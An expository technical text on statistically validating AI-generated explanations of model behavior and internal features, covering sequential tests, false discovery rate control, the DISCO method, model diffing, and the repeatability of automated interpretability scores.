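A maximum of 72 probes works well, because if the true accuracy is 80% or 95%, the test reaches that maximum without a decision only 2% to 3% of the time. When that happens, the tester should report the explanation as undecided and include the counts so that someone else can continue. Neither the maximum nor the lower limit can add false passes, because both only end tests that haven't passed. So the tester can also give up early for any other reason, such as running out of money.

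The lower limit determines how many good explanations the tester loses. At 0.05, the test abandons at most 5% of explanations that are 95% accurate. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter limit. It tests hypotheses in rounds, drops any whose running product falls below 0.99, and stops testing the rest when the product reaches 50 or after three rounds. If a tester applied the 0.99 limit after every probe, one error in the first nine probes would end the test, and at least 37% of explanations that are 95% accurate would fail. The limit is less harsh in the paper because each round contains a batch of responses, and quick rejection makes sense when an agent can always propose another hypothesis.

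When a tester rewrites an explanation after seeing its errors, the result is a new explanation, so its product starts again at 1 and the probes that prompted the rewrite don't count. Each rewrite could also pass by luck. If a tester tries ten versions, each 80% accurate, and uses new probes every time, the chance that at least one passes is more than a third.

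## Testing many explanations at once

Suppose an AI agent proposes 200 explanations of a model's behavior, of which 20 are true. A tester checks each one at the 5% level with 80% power. On average, 16 of the true explanations and 9 of the 180 false ones pass, so 36% of the accepted explanations are false, even though each test has a false positive rate of 5%.

The share of accepted explanations that are false depends heavily on how many candidates are true. If 100 of the 200 were true, about 6% of the accepted explanations would be false, compared with 86% if only 2 were true. A tester rarely knows how many candidates are true, so the method has to work whatever that number is.

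### Selecting and testing on separate data

An agent that reads hundreds of responses will notice some patterns that are due to chance, and testing those patterns on the same responses will seem to confirm them. Picking the highest-scoring of many explanations also makes it look more accurate than it is. Suppose 20 explanations all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a tester tries each one on its own 50 probes. The highest of the 20 scores will average 90%. Because that explanation led by chance, it will average 80% on another 50 probes.

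The remedy is to write and choose explanations using one part of the data and test them on the rest. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents an early system that does this to describe how two collections of text differ. A language model proposes differences and screens them on half of each collection, and crowdworkers then check a selection of them on the other half.

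One finding was that reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the main airline. The gap was 0.38 on the first half and 0.16 on the second, on a scale where 1 means a trait appears in every text in one collection and in none in the other. The gap shrank for all five findings that Zhong and colleagues discuss in detail, from an average of 0.25 to 0.11. Selection may explain only part of the drop, since the grader also changed from a language model to people.

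The data has to be split by prompt, not by response. Suppose an agent samples 30 responses to each of 10 prompts. A behavior occurs in 80% of the responses to five prompts and 20% of the responses to the other five. To find out why, the agent looks for a property that half of the prompts share, such as a polite tone. An irrelevant property has about a 21% chance of matching the behavior, in one direction or the other, on at least eight of the ten prompts. With ten irrelevant properties, there is a 90% chance that at least one will match this well.

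The agent has an explanation that seems to account for a difference of at least 36 percentage points. New responses to the same 10 prompts will confirm it because those prompts really differ, so only new prompts can show that politeness has nothing to do with the difference. All the responses to a prompt, and to any near-copies of it, must therefore go on the same side of the split.

### Two ways to correct for the number of tests

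Held-out data removes the selection bias, but some false explanations will still pass by luck. Suppose the tester sets a limit of 5%, and ten explanations get these p-values on held-out data.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Both |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Both |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
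| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 | Neither |
| 7 to 10 | 0.09, 0.25, 0.48, 0.77 | 0.005 | 0.035 to 0.050 | Neither |

Without a correction, six explanations would pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, and two explanations pass. This limits the chance of accepting any false explanation to 5%.

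The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted explanations that are false. The tester sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 1/10 of 5%, the second smallest with 2/10 of 5%, and so on. The fifth p-value is the last to meet its limit, so the tester accepts the first five explanations, including the fourth, which misses its own limit.

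If the tester accepts every explanation with a p-value up to 0.025, at most 10 × 0.025, or 0.25, false explanations should pass on average. Five explanations pass at that level, and 0.25 is 5% of 5. Accepting the sixth would mean raising the cutoff to 0.041, at which up to 0.41 false explanations could pass on average, or 6.8% of 6.

Bonferroni makes sense for a short list where one false entry could do harm, such as reasons for releasing a model. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for a long list of leads that people will follow up. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or related only in certain ways, whereas Bonferroni's holds however the tests are related.

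Both corrections reduce power. With one-sided tests of the 200 explanations at the start, Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% would accept only about a third of the 20 true ones, and Bonferroni about three of them. Restoring 80% power would take roughly twice as many probes per explanation with Benjamini–Hochberg and three times as many with Bonferroni.

### Comparisons that nobody counts

A correction covers only the tests the tester counts. A tester who tries three wordings of an explanation on four subgroups of prompts with two graders has run 24 analyses. If the explanation is false and the analyses are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Analyses of the same responses overlap, so the real risk is lower, but it is still far above 5%. Trying several thresholds or target models and reporting the one that worked adds more analyses.

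What matters is whether the tester made the choice before or after looking at the held-out results. Zhong and colleagues' system produced 3,296 findings, and they picked 21 for the final check, partly because those seemed likely to pass. This was legitimate because they hadn't yet touched the held-out half, so they needed to correct for only 21 tests. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% kept 13 of them. (The 10% says nothing about the other 3,275 findings, which nobody checked.)

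If a wording fails on held-out data and is discarded, that test still counts, and the replacement needs new data. The same applies when an explanation fails overall but seems to hold for medical questions, and is then narrowed to those questions.

The choice of grader alone can change how many hypotheses pass. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) ran their tests with three grading models. For one set of comparisons, an average of 29 hypotheses passed with the first grader, 14 with the second and 17 with the third. They rightly report all three results.

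### Finding what else changed in a model

Pope and colleagues look for unintended changes in a modified model, whereas developers usually check for the change they wanted. They group prompts by topic and give the same prompts to the original and modified models. For each group, GPT-5 reads about 20 responses from each model and writes one hypothesis about how the two models differ.

The test uses prompts that GPT-5 didn't see. A second model, the discriminator, gets the hypothesis and one response, without being told which model wrote it. It rates how well the response fits the description of the original model, from 0 to 100. If the hypothesis is any good, responses from the two models should get different ratings. Pope and colleagues test this difference for each hypothesis and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%.

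They first tried it on differences they had planted. They told a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone interested in acquiring wealth, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They tested 36 personas, with four runs each. To make the task harder, they counted only hypotheses from the 35 groups of prompts about other personas. In every run, at least one of these hypotheses named the planted persona.

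They then studied three real modifications. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed over three runs, for three collections of prompts.

| Modification | Persona statements (135 hypotheses) | BOLD sentence openings (50) | TruthfulQA questions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts in Llama 3 8B | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
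| Making Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The most surprising result came from one of the ten fact edits, which made the model say that an 18th-century theater director had died in Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards, the model often turned entertainers into political figures with links to Albania or the USSR when it completed sentences about them. A standard test that measured only the model's yes/no answers to the persona statements showed almost no change.

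The zero for the Harry Potter model is a useful control. If there is nothing to find, Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% should return an empty list at least 95% of the time. The sentence openings did reveal a mild side effect, as the model more often left answers blank or got facts wrong.

The Benjamini–Hochberg p-value limit rises with the number of hypotheses that pass. In the reasoning comparison, which used 120 ratings per hypothesis, a hypothesis would have needed an AUROC of about 0.68 to be the only one of 135 to pass. But 108 passed, which raised the limit to 0.04, and the weakest of them had an AUROC of 0.593. Pope and colleagues calculate that detecting an AUROC of 0.65 with 80% power takes 92 ratings in a single test and 264 under the stricter limit that applies when only one of 135 hypotheses passes.

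The p-values for TruthfulQA are probably too small, because the test treats the rated responses as independent even though many of them answer the same questions. Each group has about 54 questions on average, but each hypothesis got between 120 and 400 ratings.

### Passing the test with the wrong cause

In the persona experiment, Pope and colleagues knew the true cause of every difference. Nearly all the hypotheses (98.8%) passed statistical validation, but a model acting as judge found that only 65% of the groups produced one that named the planted persona. About a third of the validated hypotheses therefore missed the cause, and most of these described something related but vaguer. The ones that missed it still separated the models well, with an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named it.

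This happens because the test only measures whether a description helps to tell the models apart. Suppose a hypothesis says that the modified model gives shorter, more cautious and less accurate answers, but only the length has changed. The discriminator can identify most responses by their length, so the whole hypothesis passes. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses often bundle several differences together and that some of the clauses may be wrong. A tester who needs to know which clause is right can test each one separately, but must then count those tests too.

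Even a single accurate clause may not identify the cause. Zhong and colleagues found that women mention children or family more often than men when describing happy moments, but they point out that women might mention people in general more often. As with the doctors who all use technical vocabulary, more data from the same source can't show which explanation is right.

### Rare differences and missed ones

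A significance test also doesn't measure how often a difference appears. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) gives each hypothesis two scores, frequency and accuracy, based on 500 held-out prompts. A judge sees both models' responses to each prompt and says which one shows the behavior more, or that neither does. Frequency is the share of prompts for which the judge picks a model, and accuracy is the share of those picks that match the hypothesis.

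In a comparison of Qwen 2.5 7B with a version trained to give risky financial advice, the hypothesis that the trained version gives harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of prompts (17 of 500). With so few prompts, the 95% interval for the accuracy runs from 80% to 100%. Another hypothesis, that the trained version's answers are shorter, was less accurate (94.2%) but applied to 82.6% of prompts.

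Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one score, roughly frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues object that this hides too much. A behavior that appears in 10% of cases and always points to the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears every time but points to the right model only 55% of the time. A safety team would probably care much more about the first.

Their second experiment shows a limit of every method in this section. They used a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, and neither of the two search methods found this. The assumption almost never showed up in responses to the 1,000 ordinary prompts used for the search. The methods did find other real differences, such as shorter answers and more factual errors. A list of explanations can therefore have a false discovery rate of zero and still omit the behavior the tester was looking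 for.

### Behavior discovery on a budget

Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, formalize this kind of search as a problem they call behavior discovery. An algorithm may send at most B queries to a target model and must return a list of statements about the model's behavior. Each statement has a null hypothesis, for example that no more than 20% of the model's summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words. The statement is a discovery if the algorithm rejects its null hypothesis. The aim is to find patterns, so a single striking response isn't enough.

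They tested five methods that rely on a language model's judgment and use no statistics. The simplest prompts the target model to describe its own behavior. The most elaborate is an investigator agent that logs all responses and uses the log to choose the next queries. The tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and finding prompts that lead an image model to draw cats of a particular color.

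Such tasks have no known correct answers, so Madras and colleagues tested every discovery again with 100 new queries. False discoveries should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and true ones should rarely have p-values above 0.5, so doubling the number of discoveries above 0.5 estimates how many are false. The estimate is too high when many statements are the opposite of the truth, since their p-values cluster near 1.

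The five methods had estimated false discovery rates between 40% and 95%. In one case, the investigator agent concluded that an image model completes the mirror image of a Chinese character correctly less than 90% of the time. On new queries, the model succeeded 95 times out of 100. False discovery rates also varied a lot between tasks, from 14% to 71% for the same agent.

### Correcting with e-values

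Madras and colleagues control the false discovery rate with eBH, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that uses e-values (measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true). With K hypotheses and a target rate α, the tester sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

k-th largest e-value ≥ K / (α × k).

The tester then accepts the top k. With 10 hypotheses and a target of 10%, K/α is 100. One hypothesis needs an e-value of at least 100 to pass alone, while two need at least 50 each, three at least 33.3 each, and four at least 25 each.

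The proof is short. If the tester accepts k hypotheses, each has an e-value E of at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most αE/K. Each false hypothesis accepted adds 1/k to the false share, so the false share is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the false hypotheses. There are at most K false hypotheses, and the e-value of each has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α. The argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, which helps when an agent tests a dozen related ideas about cats.

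This generality reduces statistical power. With a common conversion from p-values (κ = 0.5), an e-value of 25 requires a p-value of 0.0004. Ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg would accept four hypotheses out of ten if those four had p-values of 0.04, a hundred times larger. A boosted version of eBH, which Madras and colleagues use in their experiments, recovers some of the lost power.

They first added eBH to the five methods as a final filter. Each method used half of its budget to propose hypotheses and the other half to test them with new queries. This lowered the false discovery rates to around the 10% target on average, though some rates on the image tasks were higher, up to 29%. With the same total budget, the methods lost an average of 36% of their true discoveries. The loss ranged from 21% for a method that searches for edge cases to 54% for one that spreads its queries evenly over fixed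 categories.

### How DISCO works

The eBH limits depend on K, the number of hypotheses tested, which isn't known in advance when an agent explores freely. With a budget of 900 queries in batches of 30, the agent could test up to 30 hypotheses. If the tester sets K to 30 but the agent tests only 12, a single discovery needs an e-value of 300 instead of 120.

Setting K to 12 afterwards isn't safe either, because the proof treats K as fixed. If an agent stops proposing explanations as soon as a false one scores well by chance, K will be small exactly when a false e-value is large.

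DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes) makes it possible to use the actual number by restricting what the agent sees. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

1. The agent picks a hypothesis it has already tested or proposes a new one.
2. A separate model call writes a batch of new queries for it, and the target model answers them.
3. A statistical test, chosen before the hypothesis's first batch, gives a p-value.
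4. DISCO converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into the hypothesis's running total.
5. If the total reaches 50, or the hypothesis has had three batches, DISCO freezes it and the agent can't test it again. (DISCO also has the lower limit of 0.99 described earlier.)

At the end, DISCO applies eBH to all the hypotheses, with K equal to the number the agent tested.

In the standard version, the agent sees only whether the evidence for each hypothesis is weak, moderate or strong, not the target model's responses or the exact totals. Once these labels are known, a false hypothesis's exact total gives no further information about how many others the agent went on to test, so the proof holds again. The proof also requires p-values with a known distribution under the null hypothesis, which the experiments ensure by adding a little randomness. The target model's answer to one query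 must not depend on earlier queries, so the proof doesn't cover a chatbot that remembers past conversations.

The guarantee has two parts:

false discovery rate ≤ α × E_A + K_max × P_H

E_A is the average total of a false hypothesis that never reaches the freezing limit, P_H is the chance that a false hypothesis does reach it, and K_max is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. When α is 5%, there are 30 hypotheses, the limit is 50 and the conversion is aggressive (κ = 0.2), E_A is 0.75 and P_H is 0.26%. The bound is then about 12%, well above α. Raising the limit to 200 and using κ = 0.5 lowers the bound to 5.2%.

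In their language model experiments, Madras and colleagues used a tighter bound calculated after each run. It keeps the false discovery rate to 10% as long as no false hypothesis has reached the limit of 50. The chance that one had reached it averaged about 3% per run, so the bound over all runs is closer to 13%.

### What DISCO found

The table gives average results per run. The text columns average four experiments and the image columns three.

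| Method | True discoveries, text | Estimated false rate, text | True discoveries, images | Estimated false rate, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Adaptive search with K fixed in advance | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Separate e-value limit for each hypothesis | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

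DISCO made about 60% to 70% more true discoveries than the similar search with a fixed K. Its estimated false discovery rate was far below the 10% it allows. Lowering the target to 2.5% would have reduced its true discoveries by only 8% on text and 4% on images. One discovery was that an image model draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one.

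The method in the last row accepts a hypothesis as soon as its own e-value is high enough, however many others the agent tests. It has no guarantee for the list as a whole, yet it did about as well as DISCO, which suggests that such corrections aren't always necessary. It probably did well because these agents proposed many true hypotheses, as in the case where 100 of the 200 explanations are true. In simulations where real patterns were rare, the same method exceeded its target false discovery rate, while DISCO didn't.

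DISCO also performed poorly when good guesses were hard to find. On the task of completing mirror images, it made about one true discovery per run, while the investigator agent made about two, along with many false ones.

Madras and colleagues also ran a version that lets the agent see exact totals and details of the responses. On text tasks, the agent made fewer true discoveries in this version than in the restricted one (5.3 against 8.9), and on image tasks it made about the same number. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the responses, because the extra information also weakens the guarantee and can require a stricter limit at the end.

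The estimated false discovery rates in the table may be too low because the model that searched for behaviors also wrote the new queries and set up the grading for the final check. If it consistently misgrades hedging, for example, it will confirm its own mistakes. Madras and colleagues also caution that a discovery may not hold for prompts that are worded differently.

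## How explanations of internal features are scored and whether the scores repeat

A network trained to find features inside a large model can learn millions of them, far more than people could describe by hand. Models therefore write most feature explanations, and other models score them. Researchers use the scores to compare feature-finding methods and to choose which features to study. A feature's score often changes noticeably on a different set of texts, although both uses assume it would stay about the same.

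### How models explain and score a feature

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 read the text excerpts in which the neuron was most active and wrote a short explanation of what they had in common. In a second call, GPT-4 used the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token (a word or part of a word) of other excerpts. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Perfect predictions score 1, and random guesses score about 0. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

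Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer (the model that makes the predictions) has to give a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced tests that take less compute and need only a yes or no. In detection, the scorer reads whole texts and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

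Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on "it" only in sentences about the weather, and the explanation is "the word 'it'". The explanation will do well on fuzzing, because it picks out the right token, but badly on detection, because most other texts also contain "it". Researchers often report both scores as AUROCs, where 0.5 is what random guessing would score.

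A fourth score, purity, measures whether the feature's strongest activations all fit the explanation. The scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the concept, and the tester ranks the texts from the strongest activation to the weakest. For each text that expresses the concept, the tester calculates what share of the texts from the top of the ranking through that one express it. Purity is the average of these shares. If the first and third of three texts express the concept, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and purity is 0.83.

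Bills and colleagues scored each neuron's explanation on 10 excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer (the model that writes the explanation) 40 activating texts per feature. They scored each explanation on 200 other texts, 100 that didn't activate the feature and 100 that did. They took 10 of the activating texts from each tenth of the feature's activations, ranked by strength.

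Later studies have often used fewer texts. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one of three explainers reads 20 activating texts per feature, five from each quarter of the activation strengths. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses 10 texts to write each explanation and 20 to calculate each detection score.

### What the strongest activations hide

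The texts that activate a feature most strongly are an easy test for an explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical neuron that activates only on "2000" but is explained as activating on "years 2000 and 2001". The five excerpts that activate it most strongly all contain "2000", so they can't reveal that the explanation is wrong about "2001". A random excerpt reveals the error only if it contains "2001". If 1 in 1,000 excerpts contains "2001", five random excerpts will miss the error 99.5% of the time. Ten sentences written to fit the explanation, each equally likely to mention either year, would reveal it 99.9% of the time.

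EleutherAI, a research group, has pointed out that random texts are also a weak test of whether an explanation is too broad. Suppose a feature is active in 1 text in 10,000, and its explanation fits every text that activates it but also 1% of the others. Then about 99% of the texts that fit the explanation don't activate the feature. Yet a sample of 100 random non-activating texts has a 37% chance of containing none that fit the explanation, and a sample of 10 has a 90% chance.

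To see how much such tests had missed, Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation, and the researchers put these into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fitted the explanation. On average, neurons activated on 64% of the text that fitted their explanations, and explanations fitted 50% of the text that activated their neurons. For example, a neuron explained as "years, specifically four-digit years" activated on 1959 in one sentence but not on 2003 in another.

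These explanations still contain information. GPT-4's averaged 0.56 on a measure that combines the two percentages, while randomly assigned explanations scored zero. The audit was also strict because it counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI claimed only that the explanations accounted for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior".

Among the 300 neurons, explanations with higher simulation scores did no better in the audit (the correlation was −0.1). All of them had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation, so simulation scores may still separate good explanations from terrible ones, but they don't show which high-scoring explanations to believe.

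Testing only on the strongest activations also inflates the scores of explanations that are too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from top examples were concise and worked well for ruling out non-activating texts, but were less accurate on texts that activated the feature weakly. Explanations written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths had better coverage but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

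### Features that miss matching text

When a feature fails to activate on text that fits its explanation, either the explanation or the feature could be at fault. To separate these causes, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using explanations. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature and asked for 10 more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

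One test used features from a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 tested features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on no more than two out of 10.

Ten texts per feature is a small sample, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature that activates on 80% of such texts has a 3.3% chance of activating on five or fewer out of 10. But it has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of activating on two or fewer, so chance explains few if any of the 23. Badly written texts don't seem to explain the failures either. People who didn't know where the texts came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from its activating texts, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

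One known cause is that a broad feature can fail to activate when a narrower one is active. A "math" feature, for example, might not activate on algebra because the autoencoder has a separate feature for algebra. Tian and colleagues had to leave out about four fifths of the features they sampled, because some were too rare to provide 15 examples and others stopped activating when the texts were shortened. The problem may be more or less common among the excluded features.

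### Changing one choice at a time

The most detailed study of whether scores repeat is the one by van der Ben and colleagues. They used sparse autoencoders for two models, Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. Each experiment aimed for about 250 features. Gemini Flash was the main explainer and the only scorer. They then varied one choice at a time:

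- the corpus (two collections of general web text, Wikipedia, or computer code)
- the random draw of examples (five draws, each taking 10 of the 100 texts that activated the feature most)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording (the original explanation and three paraphrases)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures repeatability. Here it is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between features. An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time, and an ICC of 0 means that two scores for the same feature are no more alike than scores for two different features. By convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is good. The table shows the results for Pythia-160M.

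| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording an explanation makes little difference to its simulation and detection scores, because the texts used for scoring stay the same. When new texts are drawn, the intraclass correlation (ICC) falls to almost zero. The same pattern holds for simulation on Apertus-8B, where the ICC is −0.05 across draws and 0.93 across wordings.

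The low repeatability across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature that responds to programming may be one that should get a different score on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor repeatability even between the two collections of web text, which this kind of specialization can't easily explain.

Fuzzing did badly throughout, although Paulo and colleagues had found that it agreed with human ratings better than simulation or detection did. Its average scores on Pythia-160M were between 0.53 and 0.57, barely better than guessing, so there was little signal to repeat. The low scores may be due to this version of the test or its small number of texts rather than to fuzzing itself.

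### Five draws from the same corpus

The next table shows the averages for the five draws, along with one feature, number 13746 in Pythia-160M.

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia average | Simulation, Apertus average | Detection, Pythia average | Simulation, feature 13746 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.61 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
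| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.62 | −0.16 |

All five explanations of feature 13746 were about formal or technical writing, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.32 to 0.71. Another feature's explanations were nearly identical, all about algebraic equations and variables, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 in every draw. A researcher who checked only whether the explanations agreed would have missed the variation in simulation scores.

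Sampling error could produce swings this large in a single feature. The paper describes simulation as predicting a value for every token, but the prompt it prints specifies one number per text. If a score is a correlation over 10 texts and the true correlation is 0.3, 95% of samples will give a correlation between about −0.4 and 0.8.

Sampling error can't explain the swings in the averages, though. Each Pythia average covers about 240 features, so independent errors would shift it by only about 0.02. The Apertus averages also rise and fall with the Pythia ones, even though they come from a different model with different features. Something must have affected all the features in a draw at once. Each draw may have used texts of the same ranks, in the same order, for every feature. Any scorer bias, such as giving higher numbers to earlier texts, would then shift all the scores in the same direction.

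The ICC for draws treats these shared shifts as noise within features, which lowers it. Judging by the published averages and spreads, subtracting each draw's average first would raise the simulation ICC for Pythia-160M from −0.02 to about 0.12. That is still poor, so the conclusion about single features still holds. But van der Ben and colleagues also write that average scores are stable across most conditions, and average simulation scores are clearly not stable across draws.

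### Steady averages and shuffled rankings

Average detection scores are steady, but rankings of features can still be unreliable because the scores differ so little. Each score is usually based on 20 yes/no answers, half of them about activating texts, so one more correct answer raises it by 0.05. The standard deviation of the scores within a draw is about 0.056, so a typical feature is only about one answer away from the average.

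With an ICC of 0.18, the standard deviation is about 0.024 for the real differences between features and about 0.051 for the noise in each score. Averaging over 240 features cancels most of the noise, leaving an error of about 0.004 in the mean. A ranking depends on individual scores, where the noise is about twice as large as the real differences.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a second draw will reverse the order of two randomly chosen features 44% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The simulation scores were no more repeatable. Two draws usually shared none of their ten highest-scoring features. When the explanations were reworded instead, about seven of the top ten features stayed in the top ten for simulation and nine for detection.

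Averaging each feature's score over several draws helps. With m draws, the ICC of the averages is

m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC).

Detection would need 14 draws to reach 0.75, which means 280 answers per feature. Simulation would need more than 20 draws even after subtracting the shared shifts. Paulo and colleagues estimated that running detection on 100 texts for each of 100,000 features costs $588 with an open-weight scorer. At that price, 280 answers for each of 250 features would cost about $4.

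### A stability check

To catch these problems, van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring several times before interpreting the scores, changing one choice each time. They recommend changing the random draw by default, because it is easy to change and often causes the most trouble. The researcher then calculates two numbers.

The check uses two numbers. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) should be at least 0.5, and the lift, which measures how much the lists of top features overlap, should be at least 2. To calculate the lift for two lists, the researcher divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, then divides the result by what random lists would give. A lift of 1 means the lists overlap as much as random lists would. If the ICC or the lift is too low, the researcher should be careful about comparing the scores with those in other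 papers.

They also ask researchers to report the corpus, how they chose the examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. All of this seems worth doing, but the thresholds are too low for anyone who wants to select individual features. With an ICC of 0.5, a second draw reverses the order of a third of all pairs of features. With 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average, so a lift of 2 requires only about 0.8 shared features. Scores can therefore pass the second test even if nine of the top ten features change with every draw.

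Van der Ben and colleagues examined only one layer in each of two models, both small by current standards. They used a single scorer, so the results don't show how much a stronger one would help. A stronger scorer would presumably make fewer mistakes on each text, but its scores would still depend partly on which texts it happened to get. The study also tested only whether scores repeat, and a score could be the same every time and still be wrong. This would happen with the neuron that activates only on "2000" if every draw consisted of top excerpts.

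### Which uses survive the noise

Averages over many features are the most repeatable scores. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed within 0.02 across the five draws, so a larger gap between two autoencoders would be meaningful if the researcher scored both in the same way. Comparing average simulation scores from different papers is much riskier, because the average for one autoencoder changed by 0.65 from one draw to another. The largest gap between types of autoencoder on Pythia-160M was only 0.15, although that is about five standard errors and would normally be convincing.

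Rankings of individual features from one draw don't repeat in the next. Someone who uses one draw to pick the ten highest-scoring features for closer study is choosing mostly by luck, and should average over many draws first. Each draw produces a new explanation, so the average measures how well a model can explain the feature, not whether any particular explanation is right.

Trusting an explanation requires testing that particular explanation. Kim and colleagues look for agreement among three explainers and among three kinds of score. This is a reasonable way to decide what a person should inspect, but they acknowledge that the explainers may share biases. A better test is to write new texts that fit the explanation and check whether they activate the feature, then take texts from the whole range of activation strengths and check whether they fit the explanation. As with behavioral claims,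 if 29 independent new texts that fit the explanation all activate the feature, that is enough to show, at 95% confidence, that more than 90% of such texts do.

An explanation that passes both tests still describes only when a feature is active, not how it affects the model's output. Huang and colleagues tested for such effects by replacing a neuron's activation with its value from another input, and found little or no sign that the neurons played the role their explanations suggested. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model write words about reputation, although the texts that activate it share no simple pattern. This difference between when a feature is active and what it does may partly explain why feature explanations didn't help predict the effects of edits in the comparison by Karvonen and colleagues.

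## How published work reports its uncertainty

Most papers that introduce a benchmark for language models don't show whether the differences they report could be due to chance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that presented new benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

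The count includes any estimate or test, however poor, so the share of papers with good ones must be lower. It is also approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers separately, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes/no question, that would mean agreeing 76% of the time. (Reviewers probably agree more often about whether a paper contains a statistical test than about most of the other questions, such as whether a definition is contested.)

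Bean and colleagues also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their questions at random. The usual interval formulas assume a random sample. When researchers pick questions by hand, the formulas still give an interval, but it isn't clear what population the interval describes.

Medical AI has similar problems. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) looked at how 46 papers reported variability. It found that 18 didn't report it at all and one gave confidence intervals. Of the 21 that seemed to give a standard deviation, 17 didn't explain how they had calculated it.

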